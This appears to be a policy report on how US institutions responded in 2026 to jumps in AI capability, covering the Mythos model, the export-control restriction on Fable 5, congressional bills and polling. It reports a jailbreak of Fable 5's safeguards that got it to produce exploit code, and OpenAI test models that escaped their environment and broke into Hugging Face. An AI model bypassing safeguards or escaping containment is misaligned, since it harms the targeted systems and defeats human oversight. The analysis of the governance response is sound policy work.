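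At that point the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the president had told every federal agency to stop using its products. On April 29, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. This was one of the first official reactions to the model.

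Oversight followed within days. The New York Times reported that officials were in early talks about an executive order to review models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. White House staff had already briefed leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but an official called talk of an order "speculation". On May 5 the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

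In late May, the president was ready to sign an executive order on AI, and the White House had invited top AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the signing was abruptly postponed. *No Gate, Just Sharing* (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026) dates the postponement to May 21 and mentions reports, which the White House had not confirmed, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied by phone.

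Twelve days later President Trump signed a text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the departments implementing it must consult.

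The first change matters a great deal because AI companies release models often. If a lab releases a new model every two months, it would submit its next model before officials had finished a 90-day review of the last one. A 30-day review would take up half the time between releases. Regardless of who persuaded the White House, the companies got most of what they wanted on the requirement that would have slowed them most.

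### The terms of the June order

The White House order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, were jointly responsible for the work.

The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials. This is the clearest gain for security officials in the episode. The tests are classified, and officials share results with developers "as appropriate". The secrecy has a sound purpose, since publishing the tests would show attackers which abilities matter most and let labs train their models to pass. But it also means that a company cannot work out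 for itself whether its next model will be covered, and outside researchers cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

The order's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that suddenly became much better at designing pathogens or at AI research would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

A developer can then take three voluntary steps. It can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does. If a lab planned to release a model to partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, officials could get it on September 1.

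The White House gave up little with the clause ruling out a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Agencies also kept their existing powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one.

### The restriction on Fable 5

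On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, so the safeguards kept the public from using it as a very capable hacking tool.

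Officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic says nobody told it why, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June 12 letter.

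The letter, which probably rested on the 2018 export-control law, applied even to foreigners living in the United States. American export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which probably explains why the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the restriction shut the models off for everyone.

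Anthropic and the US government disagreed over how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it narrow and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The company's later tests supported its claim that the bypass was narrow. Many weaker models, including a rival's and an open Chinese one, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

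Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, because the government has not set out its evidence. Officials still had a reasonable case for what they did. They had learned that someone could get past the safeguards on a model that, without them, was the best available at hacking, and they could not know how much more the method would unlock. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the same worry applied to other companies' models, and Commerce sent those companies no similar letter, which weakens the case.

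Just Security reported that this made some people suspect the government of targeting Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The suspicion is plausible but unproven. Soon afterwards, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests a wider concern, although they had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

Talks on June 15 ended without agreement. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to DW, which relayed a Reuters account of the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic also agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

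Anthropic went further in its public commitments, promising designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work with the government's testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. The June order had made early access voluntary, and Anthropic promised more of it while officials were blocking its main products. The matter was settled by negotiation, so no court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

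### Requests, partner lists and a secret framework

In OpenAI's case, officials held back one of the world's leading models for twelve days without sending a letter. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, because officials had asked it not to open the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wide release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

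The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of access process should become the long-term default. OpenAI still complied. It may have done so because it agreed with the officials, but it had also seen the Commerce Department cut off a competitor two weeks earlier.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their strongest cyber models. The approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents the shift as complete, while Quartz (2026), using the same report, writes only that the administration was "moving to take control". A White House official denied that the government approves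 releases and called participation voluntary.

Later evidence fits the more cautious version better. On October 6 Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its models, including Mythos 5.1. The announcement does not describe any government approval. Officials might still review applicants privately, but the company was again publicly running its own admissions process.

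Officials finished the testing framework on time, by August 1, and briefed companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

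The framework explicitly excludes open models. This leaves a large gap, because officials cannot recall an open model after its release. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks complained that Americans would lose the AI race if they got bogged down in rules that other countries ignored. If the next jump in hacking ability came from an open Chinese model, none of the arrangements that followed Mythos would give American officials any control over it.

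The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both criticize the result as a de facto licensing system. They are right about the pressure on companies, but a licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. A company dealing with the White House in 2026 had none of those. It also had more freedom than a licence applicant, since it could release a model unless officials found a statute that let them stop it.

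The Center for American Progress considers the secrecy itself dangerous. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The think tank accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but it wants Congress to write that into law as a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

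Congress had done far less. Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, and members introduced early bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear on October 13, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Whether Europe could get access

The letter of June 12 also cut off Anthropic's European customers. When the restriction ended, the company was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. So an American official could decide whether a European bank or power company was allowed to use the tool Anthropic had built to protect such organisations.

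Foreign governments face the same problem. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner wrote that one unsettled question was whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

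The European Commission can seek access to a model by making an agreement with the lab, much as the British government's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also request access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. That power is less useful for a model that a lab never offers in Europe.

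Neither way gets around an American export order. An agreement between the Commission and Anthropic could set out who may test Mythos and how they must protect it, but if the US Commerce Department sent another letter, Anthropic would have to cut off the Commission's staff or break American law. A capability jump in the United States therefore gives the US government influence over what other governments can learn about it. The Commission has more formal authority than any American agency, yet in June it depended on a decision by the Commerce Department.

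### Which decisions moved

The table sets out what changed in the United States for the five decisions about AI.

| Decision | Before April 7 | December 2026 | Did authority move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Companies | Companies | No |
| Test | Companies, with some voluntary government tests | Companies, with voluntary classified tests; the NSA's director sets the threshold | Officials gained influence and information |
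| Release | Companies | Companies in law, but they expect officials to ask for delays | In practice, to an uncertain extent |
| Restrict use | Companies; Commerce controlled exports of chips | Companies, with officials involved in choosing early partners; Commerce has used export controls on a model | Partly |
| Halt | Companies | Companies, and Commerce if it repeats what it did in June | Once, for less than three weeks |

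All the changes came at the end of the process, after a company had trained a model and begun using it. The framework may even reinforce this, because officials asked to see nearly finished models. They gained no say over how fast a lab trains its next model or how it uses models internally, the gap Helen Toner pointed out.

The changes are also fragile. The order is voluntary, and a later president can revoke it. The framework is secret, and the Fable 5 letter in practice lapsed once Anthropic had made its commitments. Officials gained a precedent and a set of habits, and companies must guess how often officials will rely on them.

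### Whether Mythos caused the change or sped it up

One reason to think Mythos caused the change is the timing. The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, then signed an order on testing eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported as early as May 1 that the hands-off approach was breaking down as models became more powerful.

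The order's subject is better evidence than its date that Mythos influenced it. Officials worried about AI for many reasons, including biological weapons, but the order's tests deal only with hacking, the ability Mythos had just displayed. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) justifies the order by citing models that find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits by themselves. If officials had simply reused an old plan, the order would probably have covered more than hacking.

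The government did, however, have existing practice to build on. Anthropic had worked with it on testing models before release for nearly two years, and in 2023 the Biden administration had ordered labs to report safety tests. The export-control law was eight years old. Semafor reported in August that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. One reading is that Mythos brought forward arrangements that the spread of hacking abilities would have forced Washington to make within months anyway. GPT-5.5 reached the same level soon afterwards, which supports this reading.

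Each of the two explanations fits some of the changes. Voluntary testing existed before Mythos, and the jump in capability expanded it to more companies and made it more formal. The new developments were a threshold set by the NSA, officials' involvement in choosing who gets a model first, and the use of export controls to shut off a commercial AI service. Mythos looks more like a cause of these, because it changed what officials were willing to do with powers they mostly already had.

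Mythos only partly explains the restriction on Fable 5. The immediate trigger was Amazon's report, and the quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient. The government was not responding to the level of ability alone, since GPT-5.5 was on public sale at the time and other models could find the same flaws. It seems to have responded to a specific alarm about a model that already had a frightening reputation. Anthropic had created much of that reputation by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release, which gave officials a ready reason to act.

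This makes Mythos a poor guide to other kinds of jumps. Hacking ability threatens government networks directly, and Anthropic presented it as a danger from the first day. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that showed a large advance but did not threaten computer security, and the US government did not respond with new rules.

The Mythos case supports a limited version of the first forecast. The executive branch was the first public institution to act, within about two weeks, and by June it could delay a release or shut down a model. The White House and the Commerce Department made the most visible decisions, while the NSA had an important but narrower role, so control shifted more to the president's officials generally than to the security agencies. Congress had only sent letters and drafted bills. Companies still decided what to train and usually what to release,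 as the third forecast predicts, but after June they had to consider what the White House would do if they refused a request.

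## What an accident and public warnings changed in 2026

The forecasts also differ on whether alarm leads to new laws. After Mythos, executive officials acted while Congress only drafted bills, but Mythos had harmed nobody. Later in the year, legislators faced an accident with a victim, followed by public warnings that AI could cause human extinction. If alarmed legislators tend to take charge, there should be signs of it between July and December 2026.

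### The accident at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI models being tested got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. The models were uncontained for more than four days and also targeted a second AI company, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, although no law clearly required it to. The accident was a warning shot, and it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Mythos did, because it had an identifiable victim and most legislators heard about it when the public did.

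The White House responded mildly. An official said the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, officials briefed companies on the new testing framework, which asks for models nearly ready for release. One of the models involved in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so the framework would probably not have covered it.

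Members of Congress had to ask OpenAI for basic facts. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing in a joint letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On August 10 Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent 23 questions, including when OpenAI had learned of the attack and how often its models had reached the internet without permission. They also called for hearings and federal rules.

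OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that the company "paused training" after the accident, and the Democrats asked whether that meant every model or only the prototype. OpenAI had decided on the pause by itself. The Democrats also noted reports that OpenAI was about to show its most powerful model to the White House for approval. Executive officials could therefore expect a demonstration, while the Democrats, then in the minority, could not subpoena OpenAI to make it answer their letter.

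The accident brought new groups into the debate, as Baumgartner and Jones would predict. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from the consumer group and about 40 other organisations, called for an investigation and binding federal safeguards. Many of the signatories were climate and environmental groups with no background in AI safety. They make the coalition larger but also make it easier for Republicans to dismiss limits on AI as a left-wing cause.

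### Many bills, many agencies

House members introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could move that fast partly because one of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, was nearly finished. It grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published in June. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the week's accident as the kind of event companies should not be able to keep private.

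The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, goes further. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The table compares these two bills with the main Senate proposals.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan and four others) | Commerce Department | Accredit the auditors, through a new post for AI security |
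| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Secretary of homeland security, consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary | Order a model shut down |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Test advanced models for dangers, including loss of control |
| Warner's proposal | National Security Agency | Test the most powerful models before release |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court |

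In September, Sanders and Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence, which progressives are pushing (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The ban would add a new department to the list.

These proposals make the first two forecasts harder to tell apart. If Congress passed Warner's plan, elected legislators would have made the decision, but the NSA would gain the authority. Trahan said her bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "inside the national security apparatus".

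The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Grounds for a shutdown order include a model trying to hide its abilities or avoid being switched off, at least ten deaths, and $100 million in economic damage. Violations could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. At that rate, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days, while one that earned $20 billion a year could pay for 1,000 days, so the fine is weakest against the labs with the strongest models.

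The power to order a shutdown would have done little good in July, because OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted it. The act's other requirement, to report serious incidents, might have informed officials before OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI could not have reported the attack until it noticed it.

The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no power for the government to block a release. The act would mainly give auditors and officials more information about what the labs were doing, and the labs would still decide what to train and release.

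### The September warnings

In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

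Coxon's resignation seems to have drawn more political attention than the break-in had, although no model had done anything new and no one outside the labs could check the forecast. Members of Congress called for regulation within two days. Soon afterward, several governors who might run for president made their own proposals. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing party leaders for a vote on their testing bill. By September 14 members had introduced dozens of bills on AI, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

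The most important talks were in the Senate, because they involved people who could get a bill to the floor. John Thune was the majority leader, Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat taking part. They were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court. The proposal is close to the statute Anthropic asked for in June.

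*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could introduce one before the election. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord the same day.

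### Why the bills stalled

President Trump's opposition was the most visible obstacle. On September 14 he called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was opposing new laws from Congress, not all government power over AI companies. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", he wrote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). After the June restriction on Fable 5, he had some reason to think he could manage without new laws.

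House Speaker Mike Johnson objected instead that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The labs dispute the first claim. Republican Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could later make law. Trump's view made a bill harder to pass, but Thune kept negotiating after the post.

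The dispute over state laws began before the accident, and Congress might have struggled with it under any president. In 2025 Cruz tried to add a freeze on state AI laws to a large budget bill, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The freeze would have overridden state rules and put almost nothing in their place. Under the 2026 bills, labs would get one national rulebook, and in exchange people worried about AI would get federal audits and reporting.

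The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws about how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), this would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning replaced by a national version.

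Whether replacing state AI laws with a federal standard is a good bargain depends on how strong that standard is. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Analysts at LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argued that Congress should reject the original draft, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

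The administration had also tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The dispute continued in late November.

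Rivalry between committees added to the delay. Each proposal named a different agency, and so favoured the committees that would oversee that agency. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, showed no further action by September. The Miami Herald reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman for AI legislation, and not to Obernolte.

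In the Senate, Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations, although her committee would normally handle the bill. Cruz cancelled a session to vote on AI amendments before the August recess so that he could work on child safety. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Democrats had a further reason not to hurry into a compromise in September. They hoped to win the House in November and write the bill themselves in January. One of them told reporters that the party would have its own framework ready by the end of the year for when it was in control.

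### Whether the states were faster

States did more than Congress, but mostly before the accident. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the June executive order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The clearest state action after the September warnings was Governor Newsom's order to speed up an existing California law on independent oversight. No state appears to have passed a new frontier safety law in response to the accident or the warnings.

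This is partly because most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer. An accident in February might have produced a different result. Still, the only American safety laws written for frontier labs came from legislators who had worked on the subject for at least a year without a crisis.

### Talks between governments

Unlike Congress, the president could also negotiate with other countries. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Cantwell and 16 other senators wanted more, and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

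The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

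A channel for reporting incidents can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. It made misunderstandings less likely and left each government in command of its own weapons. An AI channel would likewise let American and Chinese companies keep making the decisions they make now. It would also strengthen the president's position at home, because his officials would be the first to hear about an accident in China.

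British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30, to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to his office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for one. International talks can therefore delay legislation as well as prepare for it, and a compact of principles would not bind companies unless governments turned it into law.

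### What the next Congress plans

Democrats won control of both chambers in November's midterm elections. They will be able to issue subpoenas when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. That will give them the power to compel answers, which Casar, a Democrat, lacked when he asked questions in August.

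AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day, including support for outside evaluators and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). A few days earlier he had said that Washington should regulate frontier models as it does nuclear weapons and aeroplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). An aircraft maker needs federal certification before it can sell a new airliner, so a similar law for AI would take the release decision away from the labs.

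Van Hollen replied within days with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, hold developers liable for the risks they create and set up a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He says he wants the American people, not a few technology executives, to decide how AI develops. So a candidate for majority leader was campaigning on something very close to the second forecast.

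Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper's proposed select committee could keep attention on AI after news coverage faded, as Downs thought new institutions could. But while the Senate's intelligence committee can send bills to the floor, some other select committees have only been able to investigate. A new committee that could not write bills might add one more rival to the committees already competing.

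These proposals may lack the votes to pass. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, so a bill would need either his signature or a much larger Republican revolt than any in September.

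Choosing an agency to regulate AI may also have become harder. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and what he calls a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. The FRONTIER Act, which Jeffries had cited as an example of his party's work on AI, would put that department in charge. Democrats might insist on a more independent regulator, which would take longer to set up and give Republicans another reason to object.

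### Comparison with the response to Mythos

Congress proposed laws faster after the accident than the White House had acted after Mythos. But on December 5, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The table compares the three episodes.

| | Mythos, April | OpenAI accident, July | Warnings, September |
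|---|---|---|---|
| First response | White House officials, within about two weeks | House members, with two bills in two days | Members of Congress, within two days |
| Main result | Executive order after eight weeks; the export-control letter in June | Bills, letters and a request for a briefing | Voluntary accord; dialogue with China |
| Binding on a lab? | The letter was, for under three weeks | No | No |

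Only the least alarming of the three episodes had a binding result, so alarm alone is a poor predictor of who acts. Officials could restrict Fable 5 because they had a usable statute and didn't need anyone else's agreement. The accident happened inside a company, before any release. The executive branch had no tested power to act there, and Congress had not yet created one.

Another possibility is that Trump's officials treated possible misuse by foreigners as a security matter and a runaway model as the company's problem. Their preference for self-regulation fits this explanation too. Either way, the accident exposed a gap in the government's powers that nobody had closed by December.

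On whether alarm leads to law, the events of July to December favour the forecast that the companies would go on deciding. OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and no outside institution gained formal authority over training, testing or release. The second forecast was more accurate about legislators' motives than about what they achieved. Legislators from both parties responded quickly and had detailed proposals, and the next Senate's leaders were competing over AI. Those leaders will control the committees in January, but to change who decides they will also need Republican votes and, in most cases, the president's consent.

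## What the public wants and how much it matters to votes

The three forecasts differ on whether a visible jump would lead voters to demand a change in who decides about AI. Only the second depends on voters making that demand.

Polls on AI measure three separate things: what people want done (preference), how strongly they feel about it (intensity), and where AI stands among the other issues they care about (rank). Rank is the best guide to salience.

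Public concern about AI can be much greater than its priority as an election issue, as one American survey from July 2026 shows. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026) reports that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The pollsters also asked roughly half the respondents which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and only 2% named technology or AI (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026).

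### What Americans want

Most Americans want AI companies to move more slowly and follow outside rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, found that 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When asked about the companies' leaders, 45% said they did not trust them at all and another 29% said not much. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

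In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll ran from September 24 to 28 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

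In a CBS News poll published on September 18, Americans similarly wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

These polls came soon after the September warnings, so they may have measured public alarm near its peak. But in the 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of respondents wanted safety rules even if they slowed AI development, which suggests that the basic preference predates the alarm.

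Support for an outright ban depends on what it would cover. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). That is almost twice the share in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted to stop work on "powerful" systems for now. The two results are compatible because someone can accept better chatbots and still oppose building a machine that outthinks people. They suggest that it would be easier to win support for a ban on superintelligence than for the broad pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

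People are also more worried about misuse than about runaway AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Both fears could support limits on the companies. But security officials can also use the fear of misuse to argue for controlling who gets a model, as protection against criminals and foreign spies.

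### Where AI ranks

Gallup has the best record of how issues rank with the public, because every month it asks about a thousand American adults by telephone to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% named "advancement of computers/technology" in any month from March to September 2026. Gallup (2026) shows that the share was below 0.5% in January and February. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

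AI doesn't rank much higher when pollsters list it as an option. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters picked AI from a list as the biggest or second biggest issue, while 46% picked the cost of living. AI got 4% again in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In contested congressional districts, only 1% of likely voters thought AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covered 1,500 people in May.

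The ranking had hardly changed by the election campaign. In early October, the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a new high (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). Late that month, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

These questions may miss some concern about AI, because a worker who fears losing a job to a machine might answer "jobs". Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. But in September only 1% of Gallup's respondents named unemployment or jobs as the top problem. Counting all of them as worried about AI would have raised AI's share to about 2%.

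Two percent of voters can still decide a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a tied contest, and 2,000 of them, split evenly between the candidates, want strict rules on AI and care about that more than anything else. If only one candidate supports strict rules, the 1,000 who had backed the other candidate switch, and the race ends 51,000 to 49,000. If both candidates promise strict rules, these voters have no reason to switch. When 86% of people agree on an issue, few candidates want to oppose them, so both candidates tend to take the same position.

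### Data centres in the November election

The strongest evidence that AI affects votes comes from the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in the network's exit polls said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, both nationally and in every closely contested Senate state.

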